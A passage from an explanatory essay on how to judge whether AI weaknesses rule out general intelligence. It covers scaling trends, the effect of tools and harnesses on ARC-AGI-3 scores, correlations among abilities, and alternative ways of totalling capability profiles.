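A weakness can also improve steadily and still persist in practice. The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose a model scores 50% on a test, adults score 90%, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. If C is the compute and C₀ the starting amount, then

score = 50 + 10 × log₁₀(C / C₀)

Reaching 90% takes four tenfold increases in compute, or 10,000 times the starting amount. If the first model cost $10 million to train, the last would cost $100 billion at the same prices. If developers quadrupled their compute every year, getting there would take between six and seven years.

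The compute needed to close the gap is very sensitive to the slope, meaning how many points scores rise with each tenfold increase in compute. For a 40-point gap, developers need 100,000 times the compute if the slope is 8 points, but only about 2,200 times if it is 12. An estimate of 10 points, give or take two, therefore leaves the required compute uncertain by a factor of nearly fifty, and a handful of test scores rarely fixes a slope that precisely.

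A weakness can shrink very slowly as models are scaled up. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested 18 open models on mythology and could often read the right culture from a model's internal activity when the model failed to name it. In the Llama 3 family, the gap between what could be read and what the model named shrank only from 0.70 to 0.63, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the models grew from 1.2 billion to 8 billion parameters. The study roughly extrapolated that correct output improves by about 0.10 per tenfold increase in size. At that rate, closing a gap of 0.63 would take a model more than a million times larger.

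A weakness can rule out general intelligence in today's model even if next year's successor won't have it. The scaling test is better evidence about a kind of system than about any one model. It provides only indirect evidence about the present model, since smooth improvement with scale suggests that the smaller model already has a weak version of the ability.

### Two controlled results from 2026

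To hold the method fixed while scaling, researchers usually have to work with small models. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess. They trained language models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on records of human games, then gave them reinforcement learning on chess puzzles in 36 combinations of pre-training and RL. Over the range they studied, the score followed a straight line of the same form as the one in the example:

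R(C) = R_ref + B × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

Each tenfold increase in RL compute raised the score more in models that had pre-trained on more games. A critic who measures this gain on a weakly pre-trained model and extrapolates from it will therefore be too pessimistic about a better pre-trained one. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text.

Scores can't keep rising in a straight line forever, since none can exceed 100%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits RL gains with an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling. Shen and colleagues point out that nobody can locate the ceiling reliably until a run gets close to it. They also found that the models still struggled with lines of play longer than five moves even as their scores rose. RL taught the models to consider more and better candidate moves, but hardly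 to look further ahead. Tests on models of this size can't show whether much larger ones would have the same trouble.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse, so a result for one model family may not hold for another.

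They also scored the models by the share of problems solved in a single attempt and the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it solves it at least once in N attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. A problem that a model solves once in a thousand tries on average adds almost nothing to its single-attempt score, but the model has about a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. In mathematics, RL usually raised the single-attempt score and lowered the 1,024-attempt score. On BoxNet, a task that the Qwen model rarely solved before RL, RL raised the single-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and the 1,024-attempt score from 34% to 51%.

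Qwen's answers suggest why. After RL, the model used fewer strategies per question, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24, so it became more reliable with the ones it kept. But about one in eight of its answers followed a strategy that had not appeared in any of the original model's 16 answers to that question. More RL can therefore fix a weakness in reliability while worsening a weakness in the range of strategies a model uses. When Cheng and colleagues extended their fitted curves to predict scores later in training, the accuracy of these predictions varied with the training mixture and the subject.

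### How the curve can mislead

Outside such experiments, people usually infer the trend from successive product releases, which change scale, training and harness together. Meta says that its rebuilt pre-training recipe reaches the same capabilities as its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute, so it would be a mistake to credit the difference between the two models to scale. The harness can matter as much, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The same problem affects claims that a weakness persists. *Caliper* (2026), a test of causal reasoning, reports that going from 14 billion to 671 billion parameters did not close the gap it measured, and that models from 2025 and 2026 look like those of 2024. But the models came from different families, so differences in training could hide a real effect of size.

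Testing two model sizes is also not enough to establish a trend. On a U-shaped task, someone who tested only the small and medium PaLM models would conclude that scaling makes the weakness worse, while someone who tested only the medium and large ones would conclude that scaling fixes it.

The choice of metric can hide a model's progress. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, described abilities that are absent in small models but present in large ones, and so could not be predicted from the small models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from pass-or-fail scoring. Suppose an answer has five digits, the model gets each one right with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts. The model's score is then p⁵, which rises from 3% to 17% as p goes from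 0.5 to 0.7, and reaches 59% when p is 0.9. On a small test, the early gains could easily look like a flat line near zero, even though the model was improving.

Schaeffer and colleagues used the GPT-3 family's arithmetic to check whether sudden leaps in ability depend on how the tests are scored. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they used more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. More than 92% of the claimed leaps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

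Other researchers think this explains only some of the leaps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that scores on two exams still rose abruptly past a certain point in training, even on gradual metrics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks such as modular arithmetic where jumps remain after the metric is changed. Improvement on a finer metric also doesn't always bring more correct answers. In Marín's study, the models' loss kept falling while they got no more questions right. Such improvement is still a reason to expect correct answers eventually, but a critic can reasonably wait for them.

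Even a well-measured flat line is evidence only about the recipe that produced it. In the worked example, a new recipe that needs a tenth of the compute for the same result adds 10 points without extra compute, and two such improvements cut the remaining increase in compute from 10,000-fold to 100-fold. A critic who wants to rule out every future recipe needs a different kind of evidence, such as a proof that an architecture cannot perform some computation at any size.

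## Does the weakness persist when the model is given tools and memory?

Scaling changes the model itself, but developers can also leave the weights alone and change the harness, for example by letting the model keep notes, run programs, search the web or reread its earlier reasoning. In the tools test, researchers make such changes and see whether a model's weakness persists. If the weakness goes away, it was a shortfall, but if it remains, it may rule out general intelligence, which here means broad ability at about the level of a human adult.

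People can agree on the result but disagree about what it shows, because some are judging the model alone and others the model with its harness. Suppose a model loses track of a hundred appointments on its own but not when it has a calendar. One person concludes that the system can manage appointments. Another concludes that the model can't, and that the calendar is hiding the problem.

Definitions of AGI differ on whether tools and memory should count. Legg and Hutter score an agent by the reward it collects, so the score belongs to whatever chooses the actions, including the harness. Brockman's definition is about doing intellectual work on a computer, which nobody does without software. Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure mental abilities one at a time, and tools interfere with that.

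### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues take the strictest view. They adapted tests that psychologists use to isolate single abilities, because a system can often pass a general task by using a strong ability to cover for a weak one. They call this a capability contortion and think it creates a "brittle illusion of general capability".

A long context window can cover for missing long-term memory. A programmer can paste an entire codebase into the context window, and the model will answer as if it knew the project. But its weights haven't changed, so the programmer has to supply the code again next time. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this is inefficient and expensive, that it can overload the model's attention, and that it fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They suggest that a real memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights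 as it gains experience.

Search can compensate for a model's unreliable recall. Software finds documents related to the question and puts them in the context window, which reduces the number of facts the model invents. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this hides two weaknesses. The model still can't reliably recall the facts stored in its weights, and it still has no record of its own experience that it can update.

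"A Definition of AGI" compares a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power. A system that scored 90 out of 100 overall but zero on storing memories would have a form of amnesia, so the paper recommends reporting the scores for all ten abilities as well as the total. It also warns that people who mistake workarounds for real breadth may misjudge when AGI will arrive.

Their objection about cost is easy to check with invented figures. Suppose an agent reads a screen of 4,000 tokens (the words and word-fragments that models process) at each step and keeps everything it has read. At step 10 it has to process 40,000 tokens, and at step 100 it has to process 400,000. Over n steps the total is

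4,000 × n(n + 1) / 2

A task of 100 steps takes about 20 million tokens, and a task of 1,000 steps takes about 2 billion, so ten times as many steps use a hundred times as many tokens. Providers often charge less for text that the model has already processed, but the bill still grows in this way. Hendrycks and colleagues are right that keeping the full history does not scale. But if the harness summarises the history whenever it reaches 175,000 tokens, no step can use more than that, and the 1,000-step task takes at most 175 million tokens plus those used for the summaries.

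### Is written reasoning a workaround too?

Under the strict view, it is hard to define what counts as a workaround. A model that writes out its working before answering uses its strength in producing text to make up for a weakness in reasoning, which fits the definition of a capability contortion. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues credited GPT-5 with its results in "Auto" mode, in which it reasons at length before some answers. They gave no credit for external memory aids.

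Cost can't separate a model from its harness, because written reasoning is expensive too. The boundary between them also shifts over time. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation paper that introduced the benchmark, traces written reasoning back to a harness that outside researchers put around GPT-3. OpenAI then developed the idea internally and eventually sold it as part of a model, o1. The foundation expects the best ideas from other harnesses to move into models in the same way. It also points out that a provider may already be running tools behind the interface that customers use, so testers can't be sure they are testing the model alone.

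A defender of the strict view could instead allow only aids whose content comes from the model's own weights, as written reasoning does. This is a better distinction, but it would also allow notes the model writes for itself and any program it writes. Of the usual aids, it would exclude only search, which brings in information from outside.

Anyone who tests a system with its aids switched off also assumes that the aids are not part of the system. Tests of human memory don't disable the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories. A future AI might consist of several programs that are only intelligent when they work together, and a test that ran only one of them would miss this. Scores without aids are still useful because they show where a system is likely to fail if its aids are missing or inadequate, but they don't settle whether the whole system has general intelligence.

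### Otto's notebook

People also rely on things outside their heads. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Clark and Chalmers argued that some of these things are part of the mind. In their view, a process outside the head is part of thinking if we would call it thinking when it happened inside the head. Tetris players, for example, can rotate a falling piece in their minds in about a second, or press a button to rotate it in about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button. They often press the button to find out whether the piece will fit. If a brain implant did the rotating, we would call that thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.

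Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is about two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he learns in a notebook he always carries, so he looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address, and Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. They count what is in the notebook as his beliefs because he uses it constantly, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds in it. He had also accepted the address as true when he wrote it down, although they are less sure that this matters.

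Clark and Chalmers discuss the main objection to their view, which is that the mind consists only of what a person can bring to any problem in any place. A notebook wouldn't count, because someone could take it away. They reply that the connection only needs to be reliable. Brains also fail when people are asleep, drunk or injured, and Otto's notebook is nearly always there when he needs it.

The objection has more force against language models. Otto carries the same notebook everywhere, but the same model may have notes and a code interpreter in one product and neither in another. The reply suggests that a memory feature resembles Otto's notebook if the model has it wherever people normally use it, but not if a researcher built it for a single experiment.

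The philosopher Brie Gertler separates the argument's claim that a device such as a calculator can be part of someone's thinking from its claim that someone's beliefs can lie outside the brain. She considers the second claim more contentious. The tools test doesn't depend on it, because the test concerns what a system can do. Even if Otto's notebook is part of his mind, it may not work as well as Inga's memory. Whether notes can make up for a model's lack of lasting memory likewise depends on how well they work.

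### What ARC-AGI-3 asks

ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest case of a harness changing how a model is judged. Its games take place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each turn, the player sees the grid and presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy and teaches the basics, and later levels combine what players have worked out. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed.

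The score depends on how few actions the player needs. If h is the median number of actions among people who completed a level, and a is the number that the AI system took, the system's score for that level is

(h / a)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the typical person to complete a level scores 25% on it. The run ends when the system has taken five times as many, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%. Later levels count for more, and credit for beating people is capped.

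The model got no tools in the original setup, which ARC Prize calls the standard harness. It was told that it was playing a game and should try to win, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. It could therefore leave itself notes, and it saw a record of its earlier moves.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two other things the harness threw away, which OpenAI staff noticed when they looked into their models' low scores. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, the working it writes before it replies. Once the conversation was longer than 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold at most 42 grids. In one of the games, a person needs about 50 actions for the sixth level alone.

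### Two settings

GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. In May 2026, ARC Prize attributed the poor results to the models. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, based on 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, lists three common failures. The models noticed what a key did but didn't work out how the game worked, they mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris or Frogger, and they could complete a level without learning anything that helped on the next.

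In July, OpenAI blamed the harness for much of Sol's confusion. The standard harness did not keep Sol's private reasoning, so Sol had to work out the game again before every move, using only the list of past moves and some brief notes. OpenAI trains its models with that reasoning kept in the conversation, and its products keep it too.

OpenAI reran the benchmark with retained reasoning, which keeps the model's private reasoning available from one action to the next, and compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on these games. For a definition of general intelligence that mentions an ordinary adult, 48% is a fairer comparison than the 100% that ARC Prize often quotes for people, which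 only means that some people completed every game.

The 7.8% comes from a different set of 55 unpublished games, so it isn't a baseline for the 38.3%. It's also unclear which set is harder. ARC Prize wrote in its April paper that the public games are easier, but its current testing policy says they are harder.

The harness didn't explain every failure. Sol still scored below the average tester with both settings on, and some failures in ARC Prize's replays don't look like forgetting. Opus 4.7, for example, completed the first level of one game with a wrong idea of what clicking did. It kept acting on that idea on the second level, where it no longer worked, and never recovered.

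### Astra with both harnesses

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it on the unpublished games at six levels of reasoning effort, once with the standard harness and once with its Provider Adapter, which uses retained reasoning and compaction. The scores and costs come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with costs rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
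|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

How much Astra reasoned strongly affected its scores with the standard harness but hardly affected them with the adapter. The adapter runs also cost less at every level of reasoning effort. With the effort set to "none", there should be little private reasoning to keep, yet the adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Compaction, or some other difference between the two harnesses, probably explains most of that gain.

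Astra's weakness on unfamiliar games clearly went away when the harness managed its context better. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer.

In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web objected to how people reported this. Many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. The Next Web added that 99.9% is the score of an assembled system, while the product on sale is a model. That is true, but the adapter uses documented features that any developer can switch on. The standard harness is an assembled system too, since somebody decided that it should discard the reasoning,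 so no score on this benchmark measures the model alone.

### Why ARC Prize reports both scores

ARC Prize originally wanted no special harness on its official leaderboard. It sees general intelligence as the ability to handle problems that a system wasn't designed for, and it worried that scores achieved with a clever harness would reflect the intelligence of the people who built it. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0% either way.

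That worry didn't apply to OpenAI's two settings, because nobody had designed them for the games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet responded that harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or containing knowledge of its format were off limits, but general-purpose settings that every customer could use were acceptable, as long as testers clearly reported the settings and the cost. He admitted that testing different companies' models with different settings might make comparisons less fair.

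Since Astra, ARC Prize has promised to report both results because they measure different things. The standard harness shows how models compare through the same plain interface, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with features its maker designed for it. But ARC Prize's *Results* page lists only one score for each model. In November it showed 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, without naming the harness.

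It isn't obvious that an AGI should have to succeed with the standard harness. A person whose train of thought vanished after every move, leaving only a few notes, would probably play badly too. But the standard harness does measure a real skill, deciding what to write down. Astra invented a compact notation for recording the positions of objects, the steps of a plan and what each control did in its notes. That may partly explain why it scored eight times as much as Sol with the same harness. The standard score is therefore useful for comparing models, and the adapter score is better evidence of whether the system as people use it has the ability.

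### When a tool should count

These arguments suggest that a tool should count in a system's favour only if it meets four conditions. If a weakness goes away only with a tool that fails any of them, the system still has the weakness.

- **The tool is general-purpose.** Its makers didn't design it for the task, and the system has it for other work as well. This is Chollet's distinction, and it also fits Clark and Chalmers's demand for a reliable connection.
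- **The system operates the tool itself.** It decides when to use the tool and what to do with the result. In the harness that Karten, in *Continual Harness*, describes, the model starts a game of Pokémon with no ready-made tools, then stores its own memories and writes its own reusable skills.
- **Nobody has built insight into the task into the tool.** Otherwise the score partly measures the designers, as ARC Prize feared.
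- **The cost stays bearable as tasks grow.** Hendrycks and colleagues' complaint about long context windows is really about this. A high price isn't a failure in itself. Astra's 99.9% cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $18 for each game they completed, but prices for the same ability tend to fall. A cost that grows much faster than the task is harder to get around.

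| Tool | General-purpose? | Does the system operate it? | Free of insight into the task? | Cost as tasks grow | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low, if the model rereads only what it needs | Yes |
| Compaction | Yes | Partly, since the harness can trigger it | Yes | Limited by the size of the window | Yes |
| Code execution | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model writes the code | Usually low | Yes |
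| Web search | Yes | Yes | Not if the solution is online | Usually low | For facts, but not for new problems |
| Hand-written solver | No | Usually not | No | Usually low | No |

Compaction reduces the amount of text the model has to process by leaving things out. If each summary has a 95% chance of preserving some detail, the chance that the detail survives 20 summaries is about 36%. This hardly matters in a short game but could matter in a project that lasts months. So a good result with compaction on tasks of one length doesn't show that the weakness is gone on much longer ones.

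Code execution counts because the system writes the code itself. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added the rules of combat, modelled the guards' patrols and compared its predictions with what happened. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had ordinary tools for searching files and running scripts. It wrote 734 scripts for the 25 public games and scored 99.95%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives its official score as 30.2%, but that is for the unpublished games, so the two scores are only roughly comparable. Because its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, ARC Prize treats such scores as the joint performance of a model and its tools. The scores are good evidence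 of what the combined system can do, but they can't show that it beats people unless the people get the same tools.

Giving a model general tools doesn't guarantee that it can use them. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where most scores are self-reported, a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw, with memory and code execution, scored 5.2% on the public games in May 2026, at a cost of $2,912. In July, four coding agents scored between 85% and 100%, at costs of about $330 to $3,000. Besides better harnesses, these agents probably had better models. When a tool helps one system but not another with the same access, the result reflects a difference between the systems, which is a good reason to credit a system for what it does with tools.

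Whether a model should be allowed web search depends on the weakness being tested. Adults look up facts too, so a model that recalls dates badly but checks them has only a narrow shortfall. If the test is whether the model can solve new problems, finding a page with the solution would defeat its purpose. ARC Prize bars web search because queries could leak its unpublished games. Clark and Chalmers doubted that the internet would usually count as part of a person's mind, because few people depend on it and trust it the way Otto, their example of a man with Alzheimer's, does his notebook. Search also doesn't help with one of the two hidden weaknesses Hendrycks and colleagues describe, the lack of memory of the system's own experience, because no website records what the system did last week.

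Hand-written solvers are the easiest case to judge, because their scores are weak evidence of the model's own ability. ARC Prize put as much human insight as possible into its "Human Intelligence Harness", which scored 95.3% on the public games. Another of its harnesses scores 100% by replaying people's moves.

General advice can be hard to distinguish from insight into a particular task. Retrodict, one of the four July agents, requires the model to check, before making a move, that any rule it proposes would reproduce everything it has seen so far. It scored 99.9% on the public games for $654. A person wrote that requirement, but it is sound scientific method and would help in a laboratory as much as in a game. People learn such methods from teachers and are not considered less intelligent for it. A practical test is to run the same harness, unchanged, on a very different kind of task. If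 it still helps, its designers built in a general method. If the benefit disappears, as it did when the Duke harness was run on a new game, they probably built in knowledge of the original task.

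## Does the weakness affect many tasks or only a few?

A weakness can persist in larger models, even with good tools, and still matter very little. A model that can't tell which of two notes is higher will be useless for tuning pianos, but few other tasks will suffer. A model that can't keep track of changing information will struggle with bookkeeping, recipes, chess and long arguments. Under the breadth test, a missing ability counts for more if many tasks or other abilities depend on it. General intelligence here means broad, adult-level ability, so a gap that lowers performance almost everywhere counts directly against it, while an isolated gap is only a narrow shortfall.

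Critics often claim that a weakness affects many tasks without measuring anything, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues did when they called the limits of language models central. Critics could support this claim by checking which abilities rise and fall together across models, by giving a model the missing ability and seeing what improves, or by counting the jobs that need that ability.

### Abilities that rise and fall together

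In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The strength of this link is measured by a correlation, which is 0 when two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion. The average correlation across a wide range of human tests is about 0.45 to 0.50. Statisticians can use a method called factor analysis to replace many correlated scores with a few underlying ones. In people, the largest of these, the general factor, accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in test scores.

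Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in AI. They downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and kept 591 after removing mostly near-duplicates. Scores on the 12 tests, which covered subjects from arithmetic to ethics and history, all correlated positively with one another, with an average correlation of 0.73. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that it accounted for 75% among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

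By this measure, the abilities of language models correlate more strongly with one another than those of people do. Part of the difference comes from the tests Ilić and Gignac used. Many had hundreds of questions, which makes scores more reliable, and none measured spatial ability, so they were less varied than a good set of human tests.

A strong general factor is compatible with the jagged profile. The factor shows that a model which beats other models at one task usually beats them at others, while the profile compares one model's abilities with human levels. Every model could be strong at mathematics and weak at vision by human standards, with the better models better at both.

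This also limits what correlations can show about a missing ability. If every model scores zero on a test of that ability, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything. Correlations therefore can't help assess the weaknesses that all models share, which are the ones critics cite most.

Correlations also don't show that one ability depends on another, since both may depend on something else, such as model size. Larger models are better at nearly everything. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks and found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. This factor rose with the number of parameters, so Kearns concluded that it was probably a stand-in for size.

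When Kearns added size to the analysis and allowed for scores levelling off near 0% and 100%, three factors replaced the dominant one, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. Adding size can't have caused the split, because a version that allowed for levelling off but ignored size produced almost the same three factors. Size also doesn't explain all the correlations between tasks, since the average fell only from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted its effect.

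Scores on different tasks also correlate because newer models are usually better at everything, and most models learn from much the same internet text. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that a general factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, but only 77% once the steady improvement over time was removed. The factor also seemed to weaken as models that reason before answering arrived. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but specialised training could plausibly weaken the factor.

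A low correlation can still suggest that a weakness is isolated. Haznitrama and colleagues tested models on Raven's matrices, puzzles that involve finding the missing pattern in a grid. Scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 ordinary benchmarks. The comparison covered at most ten models, so this is only weak evidence that a model can be bad at these puzzles without being bad at much else.

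### Supplying the missing ability

An intervention is better evidence of dependence. Researchers supply what a model lacks, keep everything else the same and measure how much its performance improves. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* for 12 models that process both images and text. They split ten tasks into 46 steps and diagrammed which steps depend on which. People wrote the material and correct answers for more than 33,000 questions about the steps.

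Researchers split tasks into steps because a wrong final answer doesn't show where the error began. If a model gives the wrong total for several dice in a photograph, it may be bad at addition or it may have misread one of the dice. Hu and colleagues therefore tested each step in three ways, giving the model no help, the correct answers to the earlier steps, or wrong answers to them.

| Kind of step | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with correct earlier answers | Share of errors removed |
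|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 59% | 80% | About half |
| Spatial | 56% | 67% | 25% |
| Temporal | 46% | 61% | 28% |
| Cognitive (reasoning) | 41% | 72% | 54% |

Without help, the models looked worst at reasoning. When they were given the correct answers to earlier steps, reasoning became their second-best ability, after perception. A critic who saw only the unaided scores would have blamed the wrong ability, because more than half of the apparent reasoning errors had started in an earlier step, while most of the spatial and temporal errors remained with the correct answers supplied.

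Hu and colleagues also measured how much depends on a single step. If a is the model's accuracy without help and b is its accuracy when it receives the answer to that step alone, the share of failures that the step explains is

(b − a) / (1 − a)

In one task, supplying the answer to a single step raised accuracy on the final question from 27% to 65%, so that step accounted for (0.65 − 0.27) / 0.73, or about 52%, of the failures. Across the study, supplying the one most useful step achieved 84% of the improvement from supplying all the steps.

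The most useful step to supply was rarely the one with the lowest score. In tasks with about five earlier steps, supplying the most useful step gave 76% of the full improvement, while supplying the model's worst step gave 36%. How badly a model does at something is therefore a poor guide to how much else depends on it. This matters for the breadth test because people tend to cite the most embarrassing failure.

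The wrong answers lowered perception and spatial scores for all 12 models but raised reasoning scores for ten of them. Seeing the problem laid out in steps probably helped the models, even though the contents were false. Some of the gain from correct answers may have the same cause, so the 54% figure could overstate how much reasoning depends on the earlier steps.

A tools test is also an intervention. Astra improved on ARC-AGI-3 when given a better harness, which suggests that its play depended heavily on keeping track of earlier moves. This method is limited, though, because researchers can give a model an answer or a record but not an ability such as learning quickly from experience.

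### Counting the jobs that need the ability

If AGI is defined by the work it can do, a more direct measure is to count the real jobs that need the missing ability. The Occupational Information Network, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, contains ratings of how important each of 52 abilities is to each of several hundred occupations. A researcher could count the occupations in which an ability scores above some threshold and weight each one by the number of people employed in it.

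The answer depends on whether the researcher counts jobs or hours. Suppose an AI lacks an ability that 70% of office workers need, but only for a tenth of their working time. The weakness affects most office jobs but only 7% of office hours. Hours are the better measure under Brockman's work-based definition, unless the rest of the work depends on that tenth.

Such a list is also based on what people need to do the work. Almost every office job requires near vision, one of the 52 abilities. A language model that receives a document as text doesn't need to see the page, so a weakness in vision would affect far fewer jobs than the ratings suggest.

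### The ten domains and GPT-5's scores

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as having the mental abilities of a well-educated adult, and they provide a list of those abilities and scores. The ten domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, and each is worth ten points.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
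| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently and without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
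| Vision | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5's zero for storage reflects the fact that its weights kept nothing from one conversation to the next.

These scores are out of date. The Hendrycks and colleagues website presents the same two models, and no ten-domain scores for a 2026 model seem to exist. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. Newer models are clearly stronger overall, but the index can't show which of the ten domains improved. GPT-5's profile is still a useful example because it combines high scores with a zero.

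### One profile, several totals

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the ten scores, so four points for storing memories count the same as four points for anything else. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this way of adding up is a mistake, because strong abilities can make up for one that is entirely absent. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a generalised mean. For n scores, s₁ to sₙ, it is

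M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The number p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down further. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

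For GPT-5, one of the ten numbers to multiply is 0, so the geometric mean is 0. Suppose that a model matched GPT-5 everywhere else but scored 4 out of 10 for storing memories. The product would then be

9 × 10 × 10 × 7 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 6 × 3 = 29,030,400

and its tenth root is about 5.6, or 56%.

| Way of combining the scores | GPT-5 | The same model with 4 for memory storage |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57% | 61% |
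| Geometric mean | 0% | 56% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 51% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 30% |

The same improvement in one domain raises the ordinary average by four points and the geometric mean by 56. Most of the 56 points come from moving off zero, since a score of 1 out of 10 for storage would lift the geometric mean to 49%. Under the geometric mean, then, completely lacking an ability is disqualifying, while having a very weak one is only a shortfall.

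Fourati's coherence-based measure averages M(p) over p from −1 to 1, so a system scores well only if its total stays high as the formula becomes stricter. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%, compared with ordinary averages of 27% and 58% (the 58% is a point above the published total). In Fourati's view, the gap between 58% and 24% shows that GPT-5's abilities were too uneven for general intelligence.

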